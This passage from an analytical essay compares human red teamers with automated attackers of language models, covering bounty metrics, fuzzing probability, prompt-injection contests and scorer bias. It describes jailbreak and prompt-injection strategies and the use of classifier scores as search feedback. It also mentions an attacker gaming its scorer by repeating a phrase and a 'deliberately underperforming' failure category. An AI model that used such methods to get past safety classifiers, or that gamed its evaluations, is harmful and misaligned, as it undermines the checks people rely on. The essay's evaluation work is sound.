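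Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar change. Testers from the two government institutes built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations, and the company then restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers had unusually deep access, including models without safeguards, internal documentation and the classifiers' scores. A score shows how close a blocked attempt came to getting through, so even a failed probe can help testers choose between two explanations.

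To compare the old and new designs, *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a *vulnerability discovery rate*:

rate = 1,000 × (high-risk vulnerabilities found) / (red-teaming queries sent).

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Two later systems kept the exchange classifier but added a first check that uses little compute and passes only suspicious conversations to a second check that uses more. In the final version, the first check uses the guarded model's internal activity.

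| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Comparing the first two rows comes close to testing the diagnosis, because the exchange classifier was the standard input classifier applied to the whole exchange. But it was also a larger model than the one that had checked answers before, and the two systems guarded different Claude models. The numbers are also small. If both systems were equally vulnerable per query, two or fewer of the 15 finds would be against the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three systems that check whole exchanges gives stronger evidence. They received 59% of the queries but account for only 8 of the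 21 finds, and a split at least that favorable to them would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The discovery rate also counts every query equally. Testers sent the final system about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly one every half-minute, so many were probably scripted or quick variations. A thousand careless variations would lower the discovery rate without making the system any safer.

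The second measure, *minimum discovery time*, is the shortest time that any tester reported spending on a high-risk vulnerability. For the final system it was 30 hours, the longest of the four. It gives some idea of how long a system would withstand a skilled attacker, but it depends heavily on how many vulnerabilities testers find. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, so its minimum is also its average. The measure also excludes time spent by testers who found nothing, even if they worked for 100 hours.

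### What people contribute

Much of the evidence on what human testers add comes from practitioners' own accounts. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It relies heavily on PyRIT, its own automated tool, but Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues argue that people remain essential. People decide which harms to look for, starting from what could go wrong in use and working back to possible attacks. Specialists in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity assess answers that neither the red team nor a model can judge reliably. People from different cultures know what counts as harmful in their own. In the team's view, only people can judge the full range of ways users might experience an answer, so its members study this by holding long conversations with chatbots while playing someone who is grieving or thinking about self-harm.

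People also identify harms that no existing test covers. Newer models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, so the team considered how a scammer could use one. They then connected a model to speech software and showed that it could run a scam conversation aloud.

Knowing the target can also save effort. A small model that can't read an encoding can't follow instructions hidden in it, so there is little point in testing that attack. But some reasonable guesses turn out to be wrong. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, yet their refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The team didn't establish whether the same holds for languages with much less training data.

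All this is informed testimony, but it includes no comparison with models doing the same jobs, and models have improved a great deal since.

Experts also need time to learn how a model behaves. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) estimated that subject specialists and language-model specialists together need 100 or more hours with a model to understand what it can do in a field. Anthropic's own project on biological weapons took more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts. The work began with the threat model: which information is dangerous, how the pieces combine to cause harm, and how accurate they have to be. Causing harm often takes many correct pieces of information, so one alarming answer may mean little. The later bounties focused on universal jailbreaks for a similar reason. Anthropic also wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests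 that it could rerun on new models.

### What careful testers miss

Careful probing is slow, so it is likely to miss rare failures that nothing about the target hints at. If such a failure occurs on one input in 100,000, a tester who makes 200 thoughtful probes has about a 0.2% chance of finding it. Weissman considered coding slips an unpromising target because "there is no logic to them," and warned that penetration testing reveals little about the flaws it doesn't find. Language models may well have similar failures, quirks of training that no theory would predict.

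Even a long search can miss a flaw that other people find. No single jailbreak in the bounty for the two-stage system drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a biology bounty in which testers spent 430 hours over seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions, while Anvil, Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, did better than people in 23 of 24 comparisons.

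Testers also tend to start with tricks that have worked before. Weissman recommends this, and puts past experience first in a list of ten sources of hypotheses. It is efficient, but it leads people to look where others have already looked. The most successful strategies in Anthropic's demo included encodings, role-play, substituted words and prompt injection, all familiar by 2025. These may have been the system's weakest points, or few people may have tried anything else. Human testing also doesn't always involve a theory. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews, describes an "alchemist mindset" among people who attack language models, which sounds more like trial and error than testing explanations.

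What testers look for depends on their background. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), another interview study, one practitioner defined red teaming as using one language model to attack another. Someone who defines it that way is unlikely to investigate how a chatbot treats a grieving user. Recruitment can narrow the group further. For the 2025 bounty, Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus grade 800 applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. This method is practical, but it may favor people who describe attacks in similar ways.

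Testers also get tired. Weissman reports that a team's productivity drops after about six months, and recommends using about four people for no longer than that. Those testers worked mostly on source code. People who test AI models may also have to read large amounts of disturbing material, and Microsoft's team says these testers need ways to step back and support for their mental health.

Findings can be hard to reproduce. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues point out that when a prompt draws a harmful answer, testers may not know how often it would work again, why it worked, or what other prompts would have the same effect. Whole exercises are hard to repeat too. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones and the matching scoring sheets for practice, and changed the rewards. Any of these changes could have affected the discovery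 rate. Better records would help. Weissman's method calls for a written sheet on every suspected flaw, including those that testers later reject, and Anthropic's later bounties required testers to document how they developed their attacks.

Finally, rewards influence what people look for. Weissman advised testers to look for flaws rather than "booty," but bounties reward the latter. In 2025, testers qualified for payment once the answers they obtained were half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to push further. Anthropic later raised the top reward to $35,000, added a bonus for more detailed answers, and paid more for universal jailbreaks than for narrower ones. Its ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also targets universal jailbreaks. Favoring them makes sense if the main worry is a novice who needs help with every step of a long process. But an attack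 that reliably gets the model to answer one very dangerous question earns much less, and the vulnerability discovery rate doesn't count it.

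## When does cheap random search beat careful search?

A script may need thousands of attempts to find a failure that an expert finds in ten, and still cost less to run than the expert costs to hire. Software testers have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, and you can follow their main results with basic probability.

Suppose every random attempt has the same chance, p, of landing in a failure region and making the target fail. All n independent attempts miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

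1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Region hit once in 1,000 attempts | Region hit once in 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | practically 100% | over 99.99% |

If each independent attempt has probability p of hitting a region, a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3/p attempts. That is 3,000 attempts when p is 1 in 1,000, and 3 million when p is 1 in a million. The value of p depends on the generator as well as the target, and it is zero for a region that the generator can't reach.

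### What a careful attempt has to achieve

Let a careful attempt cost c times as much as a random one and succeed with probability q. The budget for n random attempts then pays for n/c careful ones. Careful search is the better bet if (1 − q)^(n/c) is smaller than (1 − p)ⁿ. The n cancels, which leaves

q > 1 − (1 − p)^c ≈ cp, when cp is small.

A careful attempt that costs c times as much as a random one needs roughly c times the chance of success to be as cost-effective. For example, suppose a script costs $0.01 per attempt, including scoring, and an expert charges $100 an hour and makes 20 attempts an hour. Each careful attempt costs $5, so c is 500.

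| Chance of success per scripted attempt | Chance the expert needs per attempt to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

An expert is almost never worth the fee for finding common failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, the expert's guesses need to be right only once in 2,000 times to match scripted attempts for the same money. If they are right once in 200 times, spending $1,000 on the expert gives a 63% chance of finding the failure, while spending it on 100,000 scripted attempts gives a 9.5% chance.

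The rule assumes that careful attempts are independent, which overstates the expert's chance of success. If all 200 attempts test a single idea, and that idea has a 1-in-200 chance of being right, the $1,000 buys a 0.5% chance of success instead of 63%. Real experts' chances fall somewhere in between, and they improve if the expert drops a failing idea early.

### What feedback changes

Some failures take several correct steps to trigger. Suppose there are four, and a random guess gets each one right once in 100 tries. A blind search has to get all four right at once, which takes 100⁴, or 100 million, attempts on average. If the tester can recognize each correct step and keep it, the search takes about 100 attempts per step, or 400 in all.

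Software testers get this kind of feedback in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watch for crashes. Many fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reached and keep the inputs that reached something new. This lets them work gradually deeper into a program (Böhme and Cadar, *Fuzzing*, 2020).

Feedback helps the script far more than the expert. Keep the prices from before, and suppose the expert gets each step right once in five tries:

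| | Script | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| **No feedback** | 100 million attempts, $1 million | 625 attempts, $3,125 |
| **Each correct step is recognizable** | 400 attempts, $4 | 20 attempts, $100 |

An expert tester is worth the money when failed attempts show no partial progress, as with an assistant that leaks data only in response to one exact product code. When every attempt shows how close it came, cheap random search is the better value. Access to a safety classifier's scores moves a test toward this second case, so a developer who shares those scores with human testers should probably give them to a script as well.

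### Random testing against partition testing

The older debate in software was about partition testing, in which testers divide all inputs into classes and try at least one from each. A red team does something similar when it writes one test for every entry in a list of harms. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two books from the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" way to design tests, and the other recommended it for the final testing of a program.

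Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, simulated random and partition testing, using 25 or 50 input classes with one partition test in each. Inputs from a few classes almost always failed, while inputs from the rest rarely or never did. Partition testing was only slightly better, and 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Partitioning was therefore worthwhile only if it increased the effort per test by less than 28%.

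This result surprised many testers, and Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, tried to overturn it by varying the number of classes, the number of tests and the failure rates. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing throughout. Even a perfect partition helps less than one might expect. If there are 25 equally large classes and one of them always fails, one test per class is certain to find it, while 25 random tests find it 64% of the time and 74 find it 95% of the time.

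A bad partition can be much worse than none. *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) shows mathematically when partition testing can be better than random testing, equal to it or many times worse. For an example of the last case, suppose a red team's list has 100 categories, but one of them, "general questions," covers 99% of what users ask. All the failures are in that category, where 1% of questions cause one. Because the other 99 categories contain no failures, one test per category has only a 1% chance of finding one, while 100 randomly chosen user questions have a 63% chance.

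Later work, which Chen and colleagues review, found that partitioning is safe if each class gets a number of tests proportional to its size. Under certain conditions, this is the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, no matter where the failures are. Red teams can seldom use it because nobody knows how large a category of prompts is.

Hamlet and Taylor did find that partitioning clearly helped when testers already suspected where the failures were and drew small classes around those places. They proposed "suspicion testing," which concentrates on code that an inexperienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, or that makes its designer uneasy. This is close to hypothesis-driven probing, and the advantage comes from how good the suspicions are, while dividing up the inputs neatly adds little.

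They also warned against treating a clean result as reassurance. Passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To show with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about 4.6 million passed tests, drawn to match ordinary use.

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partitioning were incorrect. The simulations are also limited as evidence about coverage, since they measured the chance of finding at least one failure.

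### When to switch methods

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, counted distinct errors and included the time each test takes. They assumed that inputs fall into classes, and that the inputs in a class either all work or all fail in the same way. They then compared random testing with an ideal systematic method, better than any real one, that tests every class exactly once.

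Even so, the ideal method loses if it is too slow. To establish that a program works for a share x of its inputs, its cost per test must stay below about

1/(e·x(1 − x))

times the cost of a random test, where e is about 2.718. For 90% of inputs, this comes to 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. The bound is generous. With classes of equal size, the real limit is about 2.6.

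In one example, a program's inputs fall into 1,000 equal classes, 15 of which contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, random testing has found about eight errors and systematic testing six. After 1,600 units, both have found 12. Systematic testing finds all 15 by 2,000 units, while random testing keeps repeating classes it has already tested.

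Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once finding the next new class at random is expected to take longer than running a systematic test. In their simulations, this combination roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods.

A red team could apply the same idea to attack families. Say a script finds its first family after 200 attempts, a second after another 5,000 and a third after another 60,000. At a cent per attempt, those finds cost $2, $50 and $600. If an expert could find a new family in four hours for a total of $400, the team should have switched to the expert before the third. The team has to make that decision without knowing how many attempts the next family will take, but Good–Turing and related estimators can help forecast the number.

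The theoretical case for random testing is weaker when a few classes are huge and very many are tiny. In simulations of this case, systematic testing remained worthwhile even when each test took much more effort. Language model failures may well follow this pattern, with a few easy jailbreaks and a long tail of odd ones.

### Why each new find costs more than the last

A long tail also explains why adding machines eventually helps very little. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analyzed more than four years of computing time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. With 512 machines instead of one, the average time to expose a set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours and 40 minutes to under a minute. But the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs to be found in the same time.

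Both results follow from adding up the hitting probability over all S regions:

expected regions found = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ], for i from 1 to S.

Suppose a random attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting each of five regions of a target, a 1 in 1,000 chance for each of another five, 1 in 10,000 for five more, and so on. At a cent per attempt, finding nearly all of the first five takes about 300 attempts and costs $3. Finding the next five brings the total to $30, and the five after that bring it to $300. The number of regions found rises steadily only when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

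The pattern depends on how widely the probabilities vary between regions. If every region were equally likely, random search would find most of them at around the same time, and the exponential growth in effort would disappear. Böhme and Falk infer from their data that the probabilities vary widely. They simulated larger fleets of machines by compressing the timeline of recorded runs, as if the same fuzzer had worked faster. This assumes nothing is lost to coordination, so real fleets would do worse. In a few programs, even exponentially more machines didn't produce steady gains. On the network tool Wireshark, for example, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

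Nobody has shown that failure regions in language models have the same spread. If they do, rerunning known attacks after a repair takes little compute, and nearly all of the budget goes to searching for new ones. A generator that makes rare inputs ten times more likely would then help as much as ten times the hardware, which is why Böhme and Falk recommend smarter fuzzers over more machines.

### A flaw that random testing missed for 16 years

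FFmpeg is a free library that decodes video in most browsers, phones and streaming services, and testers have fuzzed it for years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that an Anthropic model had found a flaw in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed since 2010. The model read the source code, identified possible vulnerabilities, and ran the program to check whether they were real.

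The flaw is that the decoder numbers the pieces of each video frame but also reserves one high number to mean "no piece here." Ordinary video has only a handful of pieces per frame, so the count never gets that high. A frame with far more pieces would reach the reserved number, and the decoder would then write data outside its own memory.

Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times, according to an Anthropic figure that PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. They missed the flaw because the line fails only at one extreme value. Coverage feedback probably helped little, since adding pieces to a frame mostly runs the same code more often. Someone reading the code can see the clash without producing any video. Random testing can also fail because it seldom reaches the faulty code. In the smart-card software OpenSC, Anthropic found a flaw in a line that fuzzers rarely ran because an input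 had to meet many conditions first.

Several hundred runs of the careful search on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities. Each run therefore cost tens of dollars, compared with a tiny fraction of a cent for one fuzzing input. The search also used some brute-force methods. Carlini and colleagues partitioned it by giving each run a different file, so that the runs wouldn't all find the same bug, and added suspicion testing by starting with the files that the model had rated most suspicious. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* (2026), another FFmpeg flaw that the company credits to the model involves a fuzzer-generated input.

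FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for the patches, so the find was real, though Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical. But one find doesn't show which method is more efficient. Nobody gave a fuzzer and the model equal budgets on fresh code, and a list of the model's finds leaves out any bugs it missed that a fuzzer would have caught.

### Where language models differ from software

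A fuzzer can measure its progress long before anything crashes by counting the branches of the program it has reached. A language model offers no equivalent measure, because it does much the same arithmetic for a recipe as for a jailbreak, and no known part of that arithmetic corresponds to "the code that handles fiction." Testers have to judge progress from the model's answers or from a grid of behaviors they drew up themselves. Most red teaming is therefore closer than fuzzing to the top row of the four-step table, where search takes more work.

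A model can also answer the same prompt safely on one try and unsafely on the next, whereas Böhme and Paul assume that an input always gives the same result. For random search, this only lowers p. If a generator writes a prompt from some region once in 1,000 attempts, and the target fails on such prompts one time in 20, then p is 1 in 20,000. In careful search, an expert who tries the right idea only once will see a safe answer 95% of the time, and may drop the idea. Trying the prompt 59 times gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A script should do these repeats, because it can run all 59 for 59 cents, while the expert costs $5 per try.

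The biggest difference is in deciding what counts as a failure. Carlini and colleagues used a memory checker that had given them no false alarms, and Hamlet and Taylor considered very large random tests impractical without an automatic way to judge the results. Red teams' scorers make mistakes. Suppose a script makes a million attempts, for $10,000, on a target with a single one-in-a-million failure, and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. The team should expect about one real failure among 10,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at a minute each would cost almost $17,000 at $100 an hour. This raises the cost of a scripted attempt from one cent to about 2.7 cents and lowers c from 500 to less than 200.

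## What happens when people and automated attackers face the same target?

Several studies have set people and automated attackers on the same targets, with conflicting results. In one, users who wrote scripts solved more challenges than users who typed by hand. In another, people broke every target, while an automated search broke about two-thirds of them. In two others, automated attackers did better, by roughly four to one and six to one. Automated attackers improved over the period of these studies, which explains some of the disagreement. The studies also counted people's work in very different ways, which can change whether people or automated attackers come out ahead.

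### When users choose whether to automate

The largest comparison is observational and comes from Crucible, a free website where users try to make language models reveal a secret or break some other rule. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, by researchers at Dreadnode, the company that runs the site, covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Most of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which are now far out of date. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

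The site's logs don't record who used a script, so the researchers had to infer it. They split each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. In the clear cases, they classified a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer. A trained classifier then picked out suspicious sessions for two language models to check, based mostly on the number of requests, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. If either model flagged a session, it counted as automated. The researchers classified 868 of the 19,823 sessions as automated, though they think some of those were probably manual. The two models' results often differed, with one flagging 580 sessions and the other 881.

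The success rates are per case, where a case is one user's work on one challenge. A case counted as automated if it included at least one automated session.

| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| of which scripts only | 160 | 76.9% |
| of which scripts and work by hand | 187 | 63.1% |

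The paper says that 5.2% of users automated, but 347 is 5.2% of all cases, so the share of users may be different.

The mix of challenges explains almost none of the gap between people working by hand and people using scripts. The researchers worry that people mostly write scripts for hard challenges, which could distort the comparison. But judging by the paper's success rates for each challenge, the people working by hand would still have solved about 48% if they had faced the challenges in the same proportions as the people with scripts.

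Differences between the users are a more likely explanation. Someone who can write a script may also be better at attacking models, and is probably more persistent. Persistence also affects how sessions are sorted, because a user who types three messages and gives up always counts as a manual failure. Automated sessions also contained many more attempts, though the paper's average of 472.5 per session can't be right. At that rate, 868 sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset. If the paper's average of 8 attempts per manual session is correct, automated sessions averaged at most about 72, still nine times as many.

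The paper reports that successful manual attacks were 5.2 times faster than automated ones in the median case, although the medians it gives, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of 7.7. Users had little reason to write a script for a challenge they had just solved by hand in two minutes, so the automated times probably come from harder challenges. The times also ran from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks, so if a user started by hand and then wrote a script, the automated time included both stages.

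Automation had its clearest lead on the Deeptweak challenge, which required precise control over the model's output. About 9 of the 16 users who automated solved it, and none of the 17 others did. Automation also did better on Turtle, where the model could run commands on a computer (75% to 8%), on Probe (80% to 17%) and on Spanglish (80% to 37%). Manual attacks did better on Extractor (33% to 27%), on Librarian (41% to 25%) and on two of the three Squeeze challenges, where users had to extract a secret despite a tight limit on answer length.

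The researchers conclude that automation suits systematic exploration and that people sometimes do better on challenges that need creative reasoning. The results don't fully fit that division. Librarian and Popcorn both involve a model that controls a database, yet manual attacks succeeded more often on Librarian and automated attacks succeeded more often on Popcorn (50% to 0%). Many of these differences also come from very few people. Only about four users automated their attacks on Turtle or on Librarian, and only four worked entirely by hand on Popcorn.

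The success of scripts on Crucible is also weak evidence for brute force, because users wrote the scripts and decided what to vary. Many of the scripts adapted to the model's answers. In one session of 614 attempts on Popcorn, the requests used the model's error messages, which requires some understanding of how the system works. Attack techniques that the researchers associate with human creativity succeeded 37 percentage points more often when users automated them. This is consistent with people thinking of an attack and scripts trying hundreds of versions of it.

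### Counting a crowd as one attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three changed the prompt, three trained the model on known attacks, four added a filter to detect attacks, and two ran a hidden check. One of the last two, MELON, runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction must have come from somewhere else, such as an email the agent has read.

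The researchers chose automated attacks to suit each defense. They most often used an evolutionary search of up to 800 queries, in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts using feedback from the target. They also used reinforcement learning and, for one defense, a method that needs access to the model's internals. Against the three defenses trained on known attacks, automated attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time.

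The human attackers came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They used prompt injection against AI agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The table shows three defenses that both the contestants and the automated search attacked.

| Defense | Benchmark's fixed attacks | Search attack | Successful attacks by people |
|---|---|---|---|
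| Spotlighting, which marks the text to trust | 28% | 99% | 265 |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 178 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 69 |

The percentages are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the human totals cover several models. The search succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, at 47% under Spotlighting and 71% under MELON. The fixed attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense.

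The contest and the search can be compared directly on the 29 scenarios that both covered. Each scenario combines a task, a model and a defense.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search attack | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried all 29 | under 69% |

The 100% figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search had only one run at each. This gives a crowd a large advantage. If 30 people each have an independent 10% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will succeed 96% of the time. The search did respectably compared with individuals, and the best participant broke only about two more scenarios than it did. Nasr and colleagues point out that the search's results varied a lot from run to run, and that it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Several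 fresh starts might therefore have achieved much more than one long run.

Nasr and colleagues explain in an appendix why such comparisons are difficult. Participants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have submitted the same thing repeatedly, possibly with a script, so the average participant is a poor measure of what people can do. The number of attempts is also a poor measure, because an automated attack may need far more attempts than a person before its first success and still finish sooner. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues say a more reliable comparison would have each person make the same number of attempts on all 29 scenarios.

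The people and the automated search also worked under somewhat different conditions. The contest rewarded short attacks, and participants didn't know which defenses they faced, whereas the search had access to a filter's confidence scores.

Success per attempt can be misleading. In the contest, 12.8% of attacks submitted against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash worked when it had no defense, and 32.5% worked when it had a filter called Protect AI. A filter can only block attacks, so it can't have made the agent easier to fool. More likely, different people attacked the filtered and unfiltered agents, or people reused attacks that had already worked elsewhere.

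Comparisons between automated methods have the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published result in which one attack beat another by 89% to 31%. The first attack got 392 answers to each request and needed only one success, while the second got a single answer. In their test on an old Llama model, they reached 83% of the goals by sending each plain request 50 times with no jailbreak. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model.

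### A trained attacker against contest entries

By July 2026 a much stronger automated attacker had reversed the result. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI announced a model it had trained specifically to attack other models. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt injection scenarios targeting GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in 13%.

The human attacks came from a three-week public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). OpenAI removed the human-written attacks from the scenarios and had its own model, GPT-Red, write new ones (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red could test drafts on the target and revise them before submitting a final version.

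Much of the automated attacker's advantage seems to come from the target's feedback. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training in attacks, did about as well as people when it had to write one attack without access to the target, and considerably better once it could test its drafts. The contest participants also had live feedback, but they were free to spread their effort over 13 models and 41 scenarios. A few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately.

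It is also unclear how well the 13% reflects what the participants achieved together. OpenAI's announcement describes the two figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper describes them as average success rates. An average can be low even if somebody broke nearly every scenario, a result that would count as close to 100% under the rule Nasr and colleagues used. The contest's own overall success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so their 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

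The gap between 84% and 13% is still informative. GPT-Red attacked scenarios unlike those in its training, and it also broke into a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. But Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would not. The comparison didn't measure that ability, because the scenarios were fixed in advance.

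Other automated attackers have done well against defenses that held up against people. Anthropic's Anvil outperformed the testers in a biology bounty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the institute's automated attack succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers, against which human testers had managed only one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours.

### Is an equal number of queries fair?

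One apparent solution is to give both sides the same budget. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-OSS-20B in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their system starts from a set of seeds, has a language model write variations, and keeps those that score well or add something new. It must also cover six categories of failure, including leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. They gave every method the same number of queries and compared the system with three AI safety experts, a set of known attack templates, random prompts, and AdvPrompter, an earlier model that writes attacks automatically.

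| Method | Validated vulnerabilities | Categories with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| System of Wei and colleagues | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| Templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| Three experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |

Giving two programs the same number of queries is a natural way to compare them, since queries are most of the expense of running a program. People are limited mainly by time. Suppose the budget was 1,000 queries, the limit Wei and colleagues set on the number of attacks in their system's final collection. At the speed they report, their system could run and score that many in about eight minutes. An expert who makes 20 attempts an hour would need 50 hours. Twelve finds would be a poor result for 50 hours of work but a good one for five, so the comparison means little without knowing how long the experts worked. The paper defines discovery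 rate as finds per unit of time, but its "3.9× higher discovery rate" is simply 47 divided by 12, which doesn't account for time.

Giving people and automated attackers the same number of queries can also favor people. Wei and colleagues estimate that their system spends $12.50 per vulnerability and saves 3.9 hours of human labor on each. Finding 47 vulnerabilities would therefore cost about $588, which would buy less than six hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. If experts need about 3.9 hours per vulnerability, the same money would pay for them to find only one or two, and they would have looked far worse with equal spending than they did with equal queries.

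But $12.50 covers only running the system, and building an automated attacker can cost far more. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent flagship models. A developer that tests every new release can spread the training cost over many tests, but a company that wants to check one chatbot might do better to hire an expert for a week.

Whatever the budget, people and machines should be able to work in their normal way. Professional red teamers use scripts for repetitive work, as many Crucible users did. A strict query limit makes scripts pointless, because every repetition counts against it. A comparison would be more informative if it gave both sides the same amount of money, let people use any tools they like, and plotted the number of distinct finds against spending. With several people and several independent runs of the program,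 the plot would also show how much of the difference between the two sides is luck.

### Scorers can favor one side

Even with equal budgets, the scorer may judge the two sides' attacks differently. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the scorer accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured success rate will then be, on average,

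TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose people and a program both truly succeed half the time. On people's attacks, the scorer counts 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successful, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the program's attacks, it counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successful, so the measured rate is 60%. The scorer is right 80% of the time in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the cause of this 14-point gap. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the scorer's errors separately for each method of attack.

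Automated attackers are especially likely to benefit from this kind of scoring error because many of them train on a scorer's output. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing that the defense had failed. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

Wei and colleagues had experts validate their system's findings, which removes the most obvious errors. But they also designed the system, chose the six categories and wrote the scoring rules, so the test may favor their system over outside experts. Some of the findings are also debatable. In one example of "data exfiltration," the model made up realistic personal details, which could cause harm but doesn't leak anyone's data.

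### Did either side find something the other missed?

Suppose people and a program each find ten attack families. The second attacker adds nothing to coverage if the two lists are identical, but doubles the number of families found if they don't overlap. The attackers' success rates could be the same in both cases, so studies need to compare the lists to tell the difference, but hardly any do.

Wei and colleagues come closest among the studies with a human comparison group. Their main result looks different when you count categories instead of vulnerabilities, because AdvPrompter and the old templates also reached all six. When they removed the requirement to cover every category, their system still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two categories, while the experts' 12 were spread over five. Six broad categories are a crude measure of coverage, though.

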